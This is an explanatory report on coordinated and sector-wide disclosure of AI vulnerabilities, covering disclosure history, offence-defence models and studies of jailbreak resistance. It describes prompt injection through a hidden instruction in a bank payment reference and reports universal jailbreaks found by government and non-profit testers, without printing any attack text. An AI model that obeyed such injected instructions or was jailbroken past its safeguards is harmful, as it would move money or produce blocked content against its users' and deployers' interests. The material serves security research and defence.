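# Disclosing AI vulnerabilities to whole industries

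## What does it mean to disclose an AI vulnerability to a whole industry?

Vulnerability disclosure is the process by which people who know of a weakness in a system tell the firm that made it, the firms that use it, and eventually the public. The practice began with ordinary software, where researchers and software makers have argued over its rules for more than thirty years. Artificial intelligence has widened the range of things to disclose. A researcher may find a wording that gets a chatbot past its safeguards, or discover that a synthetic voice passes a bank's telephone security, and the same weakness may exist at hundreds of firms that bought similar products or rely on similar checks. Disclosing it to the whole industry means sending a sector-wide warning, a notice of the flaw or threat to every firm in that industry, in private or in public. The warning helps firms guard against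 a weakness they might not otherwise know about, but a notice sent to thousands of defenders may well reach attackers too, and it may arrive before anyone has a fix.

### The basic terms

A bank might have a customer-service agent, which is a language model (software that reads and writes ordinary text) connected to the bank's systems so that it can look up balances, explain fees and make transfers.

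Many of the standard definitions come from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of weaknesses from the people who find them to the people who can fix them. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit security policy. This broad definition covers bad configuration and poor design as well as programming errors. An implicit policy might be that a bank's agent must not read out a stranger's balance, even if the bank never wrote this down. For everyday use, CERT/CC narrows the term to an exploitable and probably unintended feature that lets attackers do things they otherwise couldn't. For example, the bank's agent might move money out of any account whose number a customer types in, without checking whose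 account it is.

For AI systems, a broader term than "vulnerability" is also useful. An AI flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that lets its safety or security policy fail, with or without an attacker. For example, an agent that occasionally tells one customer another's balance without being asked has a flaw, even if nobody knows how to exploit it.

An exploit is the means of using a vulnerability. CERT/CC describes it as software, though against a language model it may be a paragraph of plain English. At the bank, it would be the message a thief sends the agent to trigger the unauthorised transfer. Some exploits, called proofs of concept, exist only to show that the weakness is real. A researcher might use one to move one pound between two of her own accounts.

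A patch is an update from a product's maker that fixes the vulnerability. Here, it is a new version of the agent that checks who owns an account before it moves anything. The patch protects nobody until the bank installs it. Switching off transfers in the meantime would be a mitigation, a step that reduces exposure whether or not it removes the weakness.

"Zero-day" is harder to define. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a zero-day attack as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. It would be a zero-day attack if thieves drained accounts through the transfer weakness before the bank or its supplier knew about it. CERT/CC avoids the term "zero-day vulnerability" and refers readers to a 2015 essay by Allen Householder, which compares defining a zero-day exploit to nailing jelly to a wall.

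The last two terms are specific to AI. A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, as when a customer finds wording that gets the bank's agent to draft a scam e-mail. A jailbreak is universal if it works for many kinds of harmful request. Prompt injection puts instructions into material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a fraudster might send a customer a small payment with an instruction hidden in the reference line, which the agent obeys when it reads the customer's account history. The customer is the victim in this case and probably never sees the instruction, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

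Writers differ on what "prompt injection" covers. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI includes both direct and indirect prompt injection. In the direct kind, the attacker types the hostile instruction himself. This overlaps heavily with jailbreaking, and many security writers use "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind.

### Three kinds of warning

Industries receive warnings about AI that sound alike and call for quite different responses, because the weakness sits in a different place each time.

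Sometimes the warning concerns a flaw in an AI system that the firms themselves use. Suppose the payment-reference trick works on one bank's agent, and forty other banks bought their agents from the same supplier or built them on the same model. The supplier or the model's developer can try to fix the flaw, and the banks can restrict what their agents may do in the meantime.

It can be unclear whom to notify about an AI vulnerability. CERT/CC once published a note, VU#425163, on a weakness in classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. An attacker can alter an input so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category. CERT/CC then asked whom it should have notified. The inventors of the training method had not deployed the systems at risk, and publishing another paper would not fix them. The developers of affected products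 could act, but nobody had a list of them, and outsiders often can't tell whether a product contains such a classifier. CERT/CC concluded that the traditional model, in which the vendor (the maker of the product) is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit some AI problems. When there is no single vendor to notify, a notice to everyone who might be exposed can seem like the only option.

A warning may instead concern an AI tool that defeats a control the industry relies on. Some banks let customers log in by voice, and a program that clones voices can imitate the customer. The program works as its maker intended, so it has no defect to patch, and if one maker adds safeguards, a fraudster can try another maker's product. The weakness is in the login, which is secure only if voices are hard to copy. CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability fits this case rather well, since CERT/CC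 lists changes in the environment among the causes. A check that was sound when the bank bought it can therefore become a vulnerability without anyone altering it. The warning has to reach the banks because only they can replace the check.

The remaining kind of warning concerns an AI system that finds flaws in the firms' ordinary software, such as their operating systems, browsers and payment programs. The largest warnings of 2026 were of this kind, although the vulnerabilities are not in the AI system, which may be working perfectly. Each flaw is a conventional software vulnerability that can be reported to a vendor, who may then release a patch. The general warning to the industry is that attackers with a similar system could find more flaws, and sooner, so a bank that takes months to install patches may no longer have that long.

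### How the rules arose

The debate over whether to publish security weaknesses is older than computers. Nineteenth-century locksmiths argued about whether to keep defects in locks within the trade or reveal them to the public.

Institutions for disclosing software vulnerabilities date from November 1988, when the US defence research agency DARPA had CERT/CC set up in response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that had spread across the early internet. CERT/CC worked privately with vendors. Some people thought this wasn't enough, and on 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could publish a vulnerability whether or not the vendor had responded. The list had 2,500 subscribers by May 1995 and more than 40,000 by February 2000. Elias Levy, who moderated it from 1996 to 2001, recalled that vendors weren't making patches then, so subscribers concentrated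 on how to fix the software themselves.

Bugtraq's policy was full disclosure, which means publishing all the details of a flaw to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* sets out the case for this policy, which is that customers learn what is wrong with the products they own, can demand action from the vendor, and can choose better next time. Supporters add that attackers may already know of the flaw, in which case secrecy hides it only from the victims. Most vendors opposed full disclosure. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked it in 2001 as "information anarchy". In February 2002, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal circulated a draft standard for what they called responsible vulnerability disclosure.

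The term "responsible disclosure" caused trouble, partly because people meant different things by it. According to Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), most vendors took it to mean that the finder tells only the vendor until the vendor issues a patch. In CERT/CC's account, the finder proposes a timeline and may publish when it runs out, even if the vendor has done nothing. The difference matters to a finder whose vendor is slow. The word "responsible" also implies that anyone who does otherwise is irresponsible. CERT/CC imagines a vendor complaining that it is irresponsible to publish without a patch, and the finder replying that it is irresponsible to take so long to produce one. By 2010 Wysopal himself was calling the word "too loaded" and suggesting "coordinated disclosure" for work done together with the vendor. "Responsible" had already been dropped from the title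 of an international standard.

Microsoft adopted the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in July 2010. Its *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) defines this as a process in which the finder reports to the vendor, or to a coordinator who will tell the vendor privately, and gives the vendor a chance to offer a tested remedy before the details are published. A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that receives a report, passes it to every affected maker and arranges publication. If attacks are already under way, the finder and vendor may go public earlier, focusing on mitigations. Microsoft liked this trigger because attacks, unlike a person's responsibility, are visible to many independent observers.

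Little changed besides the name, as Microsoft acknowledged. It advised finders whose vendor never answers to try a limited advisory, with workarounds but no proof of concept, before publishing everything. As a vendor, Microsoft had its own interest in the matter. But the newer term describes what people do without implying who is behaving well, which seems to be why organisations with no product to defend, such as CERT/CC, also prefer it.

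Two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC now describe the practice. The current edition of ISO/IEC 29147, ISO/IEC (2018), gives vendors guidelines for receiving vulnerability reports and publishing remedies. The current edition of ISO/IEC 30111, ISO/IEC (2019), covers the work between those steps, setting out how vendors should process and fix reported vulnerabilities. Both are written for vendors, so a bank that only uses the product is peripheral to them. A working draft of the next edition of 30111 would add disclosure to the title and, in ISO/IEC's words, apply to "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities".

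Parties coordinating a disclosure also need a common name for the vulnerability, and CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers provide one. The American non-profit MITRE runs CVE as a public catalogue, in which each entry is numbered by year and serial number. When a vendor's notice cites a CVE identifier, the bank's staff can search their own systems for that exact vulnerability and know that the vendor and the makers of their scanning tools mean the same one. The catalogue fits products better than services. CERT/CC observes that operators can often repair a website or cloud service immediately, frequently without public disclosure, and much the same is true of an AI agent that runs on its supplier's computers. Cloned voices fit the catalogue even less well.

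Nobody has settled the original argument over full versus coordinated disclosure. The Bugtraq mailing list went quiet in early 2021 and returned under new owners in August 2026. Jeff Moss, the founder of the hacker conference DEF CON, welcomed it back with a message in which he raised the question for subscribers to work out.

### Audience, time and detail

CERT/CC notes that disputes about disclosure tend to centre on when the report comes out, how much detail it contains, and who receives it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* combines these into a question that everyone involved keeps asking until there is nobody left to tell: "Who else needs to know what, and when?" Each of the older disclosure philosophies is a fixed answer to that question.

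| Practice | Audience | Time | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nobody beyond those who already know | Never | None |
| Limited disclosure | Usually the public | Often before every user has a fix | A warning, without the proof of concept |
| Full disclosure | Everyone at once | Immediately | Everything, including the proof of concept |
| Coordinated disclosure | Vendor or coordinator first, then the public | After a fix or an agreed period, sooner if attacks begin | Partial or complete |

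A warning to a whole industry doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. Its main audience is the deployers, CERT/CC's word for those who must install a patch or take other protective action. CERT/CC's diagram of the process shows deployers as only "sometimes included" before publication. If banks must work around an AI flaw themselves, they may need to be included near the start, perhaps through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where firms in one industry exchange threat information privately. Whether to tell customers as well is a separate question. In 2004 CERT/CC caused controversy by advising people to use a different browser, and it has since asked its readers to imagine the same advice with "bank" in place of "browser".

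An embargo is a period in which those who know of a flaw agree not to publish it. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties take part and as the embargo gets longer, so the risk is greater when an embargo covers every bank in a country. Waiting also carries the risk of rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw while the first finder keeps quiet. Many finders therefore give the vendor a deadline.

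Detail is the easiest of the three to adjust. The finder of the payment-reference weakness could tell banks that agents may follow instructions in the payment references they read, describe the method, or share the exact message that works. The first option gives a thief a hint, but it gives a bank enough to act on if it comes with a remedy, such as removing the agent's ability to make transfers. Without a remedy, the warning may do harm. CERT/CC judges that telling the public about a problem without offering a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until the vulnerability is fixed.

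## Does publishing a vulnerability help defenders or attackers more?

Publishing a vulnerability usually helps both attackers and defenders. Which side gains more depends mainly on whether attackers would have learned of the flaw anyway and whether defenders can do anything about it. Vendors of ordinary software can often supply a patch within weeks, which is the main argument for publishing once the patch is ready.

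### Two slogans about secrecy

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire (2004) argued that two slogans that seem to contradict each other each hold under certain conditions. The first, popular among computer security experts, is that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works. The second, from the Second World War, is that loose lips sink ships.

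He separated two effects of a disclosure. It may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it may help defenders by showing them the fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Each effect can be small or large, which gives four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
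| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In the open-source case, outside programmers read the code and fix its flaws, while attackers learn little they couldn't have found themselves. In the military case, an army that publishes a map of its minefields helps the enemy and gets no useful advice in return. Information in the public domain is already so easy to find that repeating it changes little for anyone. A warning to a whole industry usually belongs under information sharing, because it greatly helps both defenders and attackers. For example, a warning about the payment-reference weakness would help both banks and thieves.

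According to Swire, computer experts and soldiers disagree because people who attack computers can usually try again. A hidden trap in front of a fort may well stop the first assault, because the attackers had no chance to practise. A hacker can buy a copy of a popular program and attack it at home as often as he likes, learning something each time, so the maker's secrets don't last long. Swire's examples were firewalls, mass-market software and encryption. A bank's AI agent is similar if any customer can send it messages all day. Secrecy works better for, for example, the rule a bank uses to decide which large transfers to check by phone, because a thief who guesses wrong may lose the account he was using.

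On this account, disclosure does the most good when many outsiders use a product, nobody can warn the friendly ones without also informing attackers, and nobody can order users to protect themselves. A banking sector only partly meets these conditions. Thousands of firms may depend on the same product, but many of them belong to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) that can warn them privately, and a supervisor can order them to act.

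Swire's model ranks each factor as high or low instead of using numbers, which is why the reviewer in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called it "semi-mathematical" while praising it. David Byrden, in a message that Farber (2004) forwarded to a mailing list under the title *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire's paradox treats disclosure as revealing every detail, which its supporters don't recommend. Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, rejected Swire's conclusion that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. He said that people know whether someone stole their chair today but may not know whether someone hacked them. If Aitel is right, it is hard to estimate how much a disclosure helps attackers, since a bank that has noticed no thefts can't conclude that thieves are unaware of the weakness.

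### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined the same trade-off for AI research. The paper was prompted by a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that the AI company OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. Its critics drew on that field too. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of the model to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that arguments made for software would apply to AI, so they set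 out the factors on which such arguments depend.

They begin with what they call counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. Attackers might discover it themselves, if they have the expertise and resources, or they might get it from one another. If thieves already trade the payment-reference trick among themselves, a public warning tells them little. (Studies of rediscovery bear on this too, but they matter most for deciding how long to wait.)

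Researchers sometimes defend publishing a vulnerability by saying that attackers will soon read about it in another group's paper, or that their own paper adds only a little to what is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe think neither consideration should count, and that a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose five research groups have each found the payment-reference weakness, and each would prefer that nobody publish the details. If every group reasons that the other four will publish anyway, all five will publish, and their predictions will be correct only because they all reasoned the same way.

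This makes sense for a profession deciding on its norms. It is less convincing for a single finder who can't influence the others. If she knows that a rival's paper will appear on Friday, the banks will face better-informed thieves from then on whatever she does, and a private warning on Monday gives the banks four days to prepare. She can reasonably consider the rival's paper when deciding how soon to warn the banks, without treating it as permission to publish the details herself.

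Knowledge is also no use to attackers who can't apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would read and understand the research, and whether they would still need their own money, equipment and skill to use it. They also ask how easily someone could turn defensive knowledge into a better attack. A bank that publishes the design of its fraud detector may help other banks build one, but it also shows fraudsters what to avoid.

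Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Less capable attackers can't apply the knowledge, and more capable ones could have discovered it without the publication.

The zone of attackers who gain from a publication depends on what the finder publishes. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading it, so the zone has no upper limit. If the publication includes code that anyone can run, the zone extends down to people with hardly any skill. One paper may therefore have several zones. Its central idea helps strong attackers most, since they can write the code themselves, while the code helps weaker ones. A trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train their own.

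A general notice about the payment-reference weakness would help a fairly competent fraudster, who could work out suitable wording by trial and error, but publishing the exact message would help anyone who can copy and paste. That is a strong reason to leave the message out of a public warning unless defenders need it for testing.

Some people argued that hostile states could build text generators without anyone's help. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this may be true of some states, but a finder has to consider the whole population of wrongdoers, many of whom have much less talent and computing power. The finder still can't ignore the most capable attackers.

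### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish a publication that contains a defensive idea from one that only warns of a problem. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew of this one, and redundant when everyone can see the one obvious way to misuse a technology. By 2026 most banks would learn nothing new from a bulletin that fraudsters can clone voices, but they might learn a great deal from one reporting that a particular brand of voice check accepts the clones.

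The next factor is how many additional people will work on a solution. With software, the traditional hope is that publication will lead outside experts to work on one. But this helps only if a solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a fairly superficial change could remove the weakness or whether the weakness is fundamental to the system, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defence.

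Finally, the solution has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can change the code once and protect every visitor. Other remedies, some of them expensive, require thousands of people to act separately. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in master-key systems that let someone with the key to one door work out the key that opened every door in the building. According to Blaze, the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Publishing weaknesses was normal in computer security, the field Blaze came from, but fixes take much longer to reach people who use locks.

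Nearly all these factors favor disclosing software vulnerabilities. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates install it. New flaws also appear constantly and are easier to find than most scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find a given one without help. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reasonable case for public disclosure, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare the patch.

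They expect publishing to help defenders less in AI than in software, because AI can exploit habits as well as programs. In their example, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The fraud worked because people take a familiar voice as good evidence of who is speaking. No software patch can remove that habit, and people would lose something useful if they gave it up. Detecting the fakes may not solve the problem either. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news articles, filtered out the articles that its detection system caught and found the rest harder to detect. Screening telephone calls for synthetic voices might require surveillance of ordinary conversations and would sometimes flag real people.

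Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They support this with examples but no measurements, and they leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, which could outweigh the harm. Some habits are also much easier to change than others. A bank can drop voice checks from its telephone service, but the public can't simply stop trusting voices, so a warning about cloned voices may help banks more than their customers.

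### A simple test

A finder who has thought through these factors still has to combine them. The test below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers.

Let q be the chance that attackers hold the flaw if nobody gives a warning, and let a be the chance if someone does. Let m be the share of exposure that the warning removes, which is the share of exposed firms it reaches multiplied by the share of those firms able to act on it. Suppose that N firms are exposed, and that each loses an amount L if attackers hold the flaw and the firm has not protected itself. Under silence the expected loss is qNL. After a warning, only the share 1 − m of the firms remains exposed, so the expected loss is a(1 − m)NL. N and L cancel, and warning reduces the expected loss when

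a(1 − m) < q.

The same condition can be written as m > 1 − q/a. If a warning doubles the chance that attackers know about the flaw, it must protect more than half of the exposure to be worthwhile. If attackers would have known everything in the warning anyway, then a = q, and the warning is worthwhile if it protects anyone.

Suppose that q is 0.30 for the payment-reference weakness. If the finder warns only the members of an ISAC, she reaches 60% of the exposed banks, and some leakage raises the attackers' chance to 0.40. If she publishes full details, she reaches 95% of the banks and raises the attackers' chance to 0.80. At first, 60% of the banks she reaches can act on the warning, for example by stopping their agents from making transfers. That share rises to 90% once the supplier releases a fix.

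| Choice | Attackers' chance | m without a fix | Loss without a fix | m with a fix | Loss with a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Members-only warning | 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.256 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.184 |
| Full public detail | 0.80 | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0.344 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.116 |

Each loss is a fraction of what the banks would lose if attackers were certain to have the flaw and no bank had protected itself. Without a fix, the members-only warning is best and full publication is worse than saying nothing, but full publication is best if there is a fix. With the other numbers unchanged, silence is best while fewer than about 42% of banks can act, the members-only warning is best from there to about 77%, and full publication is best above that. This is roughly the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure.

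The private warning raises the chance that thieves hold the flaw from 0.30 to 0.40. If it leaks badly enough to push that chance above about 0.47, it does worse than staying silent until the fix arrives. It also treats banks unequally. The 40% of banks outside the ISAC don't receive the warning, so their expected loss rises by a third while the total falls. A finder who cares about the smallest banks might reject the private warning even though it comes out best on the test, or look for a way to warn them too.

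All this unrealistically assumes that every exposed firm would lose the same amount and that firms which can act do so immediately and completely. If the ISAC's members hold most of the customers' money, the 60% figure understates how much a private warning protects. If banks take a month to act, thieves who learn of the flaw from the warning have a month to use it, which weakens the case for full publication most. The test also treats "attackers hold the flaw" as a yes-or-no matter, though one careful gang and ten thousand opportunists would do very different amounts of damage.

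### What happened after software disclosures

Publication may also hurry the vendor, an effect the simple test leaves out. In 2005 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two co-authors used records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database to study how vendors of ordinary software respond to disclosure. They concluded that early disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner, and that vendors patch faster when CERT/CC discloses the flaw. The second finding may arise partly because CERT/CC handles flaws that vendors would have hurried to fix anyway. If publication brings a patch forward, it raises the share of firms able to act, which favours publishing, but it can't do this where no vendor can fix the problem.

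Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities is not worth doing, because it did not seem to improve software quality much. He had also found that a large fraction of users still had not taken adequate precautions weeks after information about a vulnerability became available. If that is typical, a published patch leaves many people exposed to attackers who have read about the flaw it fixes.

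In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attackers' behaviour using 14 honeypots, which are computers placed on the internet to attract attacks. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so attacks on it are easy to tell from ordinary traffic. They recorded traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 vulnerabilities picked at random from a public catalogue. Some of these were still secret when the recording began, so the researchers could compare changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones.

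By that comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. In a regression that allowed for fixed differences between vulnerabilities, the figure fell to about 0.11. The estimated effect of releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public changed direction, from 0.48 fewer attacks a day in the simple comparison to 0.17 more in the regression. In a further model that accounted for time since publication and patching, attacks again fell when a patch came out, then gradually rose.

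The direction of the publication effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities attracted any attacks. Three of the eight period-to-period comparisons, each ending in January 2003, account for nearly all of the 0.74, and the other five average about zero. The secret flaws are also an odd control group. They came from a public catalogue, so all of them eventually became public, and flaws that stay secret permanently may behave differently.

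Arora and colleagues found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was made public without a patch, and 16 days after a flaw and its patch were released together. They take this as a sign that patches give attackers information about the flaws they repair. If so, releasing a patch helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it yet. It would be wrong to plan around 16 days now, because these attackers had no language models to help them. The study also counted attempted attacks rather than losses, and honeypots can't record an attack aimed at a particular organisation, the kind a bank has most reason to fear.

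In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of the security company Symantec used much broader data to study attacks that began before disclosure. They took malicious files known to exploit particular vulnerabilities and searched past records from 11 million customer computers to see when those files had first appeared. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and some went unnoticed for as long as two and a half years.

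Both sides of the argument can cite this study. It shows that keeping the flaws secret did not protect the victims, because attackers already had them. But after disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That figure is the top of the range, and an increase that large is easier to reach when only a few computers were under attack to begin with. Even so, it suggests that disclosure can turn a weakness known to a few attackers into one that many use.

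The study doesn't show how much of the increase disclosure caused. Advisories, patches and exploit code may all appear close together, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Causation may also run partly the other way, since an attack that is already spreading is more likely to be noticed and lead to a disclosure. Attackers had found all 18 vulnerabilities themselves, so the study offers little evidence about flaws that only an honest researcher knows. The data also came only from customers who had agreed to share them (The Register, 2012), and other people's computers may have fared differently.

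A finder who has already decided to disclose a flaw may care more about how much detail to give. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared vulnerabilities published through full disclosure with those published through more limited channels. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more of the target systems, and the risk of a first attack after the report was higher. A seminar summary from Temple University, apparently of the same study, adds that the total volume of attacks did not change, but they came earlier and were concentrated in a shorter period. For banks that need weeks to respond, earlier attacks are worse even if the total is the same. However, the finders chose how to disclose each flaw, so the differences may partly reflect the reasons for their choices. For instance, someone may publish everything at once because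 a vendor has ignored him, and a flaw with an unresponsive vendor is likely to attract more attacks anyway.

Averages also hide how unevenly attacks are spread across vulnerabilities. According to *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), attackers exploit only about 15% of disclosed vulnerabilities, and a few of those account for most of the attacks. Among the zero-day vulnerabilities in one analysis, two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the rest for a few dozen each. Publishing a software flaw may therefore have almost no effect unless it is one of the few that attackers want, in which case it could do great damage. Whoever finds a flaw has to judge which kind it is, with much less past experience to go on if it is an AI flaw.

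## How do AI flaws differ from software bugs?

A software bug is usually a mistake in code, and it disappears once the developer corrects the code and users install the new version. Many AI flaws instead arise from how a model learned to respond to text by training on huge numbers of examples, so there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. Developers can make a bad response rarer but can seldom rule it out. The usual compromise for software is to keep a bug secret until there is a patch and then publish it, but an AI flaw may never be fully patched.

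### Ordinary bugs and model behaviour

AI products also contain a lot of ordinary software. If the bank's agent shows customers each other's conversations because a programmer left out a login check, the supplier can add the check, and the vulnerability can have a CVE number like any other. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists CVE entries of this kind for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two popular toolkits for building models.

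A model's behaviour fits the CVE catalogue less well than a software bug does. The CVE definition covers a problem in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a customer jailbreaks the bank's agent into drafting a scam e-mail, no secret has leaked, no record has changed and the agent is still running, so it is hard to say which of the three was harmed. The payment-reference weakness is easier to classify, because money leaves an account without the owner's permission.

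Early records of AI flaws were sparse and inconsistent. Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. One was for a flaw that let attackers run their own code through software built around a language model. The other was for an e-mail filter from the security firm Proofpoint, whose scores could help an outsider copy its model. CERT/CC published a note about a weakness in a malware detector from another firm, Cylance, but the weakness received no CVE number.

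One difficulty is that people expect models to make mistakes. It is normal for a spam filter to miss an e-mail, and Cattell and colleagues think a report is valuable only if it describes a repeatable way past the filter. Some makers exclude model behaviour from their vulnerability programmes. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks and concentrate on traditional problems such as unauthorised access to other users' accounts. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

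A finder can ask whether changing the code around the model would remove the problem. If so, the disclosure rules inherited from software work well. Many real cases are mixed. For example, nobody can guarantee that a bank's AI agent will ignore an instruction in a payment reference, but letting it make transfers without asking the customer was an ordinary design decision that the supplier can reverse. The finder may therefore have both a conventional vulnerability to report and an AI flaw that will remain after the supplier fixes the vulnerability.

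### Fixes that only lower the odds

Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types part of a database command into, say, the name box of a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be fully prevented. Programmers can send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database can never run the text as a command.

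A language model has no such separation. It receives the bank's instructions and the thief's payment reference as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Developers can label the reference as data, train the model to favour the bank's instructions, or add a detector for suspicious content. Each makes an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever remove prompt injection completely, and he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it.

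Retraining has a similar effect on jailbreaks. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures in those tests fell by about four-fifths, but roughly one request in twelve still got through.

An AI developer can sometimes block an individual jailbreak. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. For Astra, OpenAI also ran regression tests, which check that jailbreaks found in earlier testing no longer work. These tests are the closest equivalent to checking a software patch, but they cover only the attacks OpenAI already knows about.

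The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards by posing as an attacker. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking was taking longer. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known jailbreak and apply it to the first system. The second required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

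That is real progress, but it comes from only two systems and one of the fields that makers defend most heavily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. A bank therefore can't assume that a model's safeguards against fraud are as good as those against biological weapons. AISI also found that more capable models weren't reliably better protected, with differences in capability accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

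In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It then tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and, according to OpenAI, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. Unlike criminals, AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and how the safeguards classified each attempt. Without that access, the same work might take much longer.

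### The dispute over fixability

Google doesn't believe that disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, defenders can use one report to block many attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their makers, and its results partly support him. For the ranking announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding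 one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two makers had therefore blocked combinations of known techniques that still worked on Google's model, which is good evidence that something useful can be done soon. Yet AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These results are compatible because FAR.AI used a basic set of public attacks and described its test as a floor, while AISI's specialists had inside information and several rounds to adapt.

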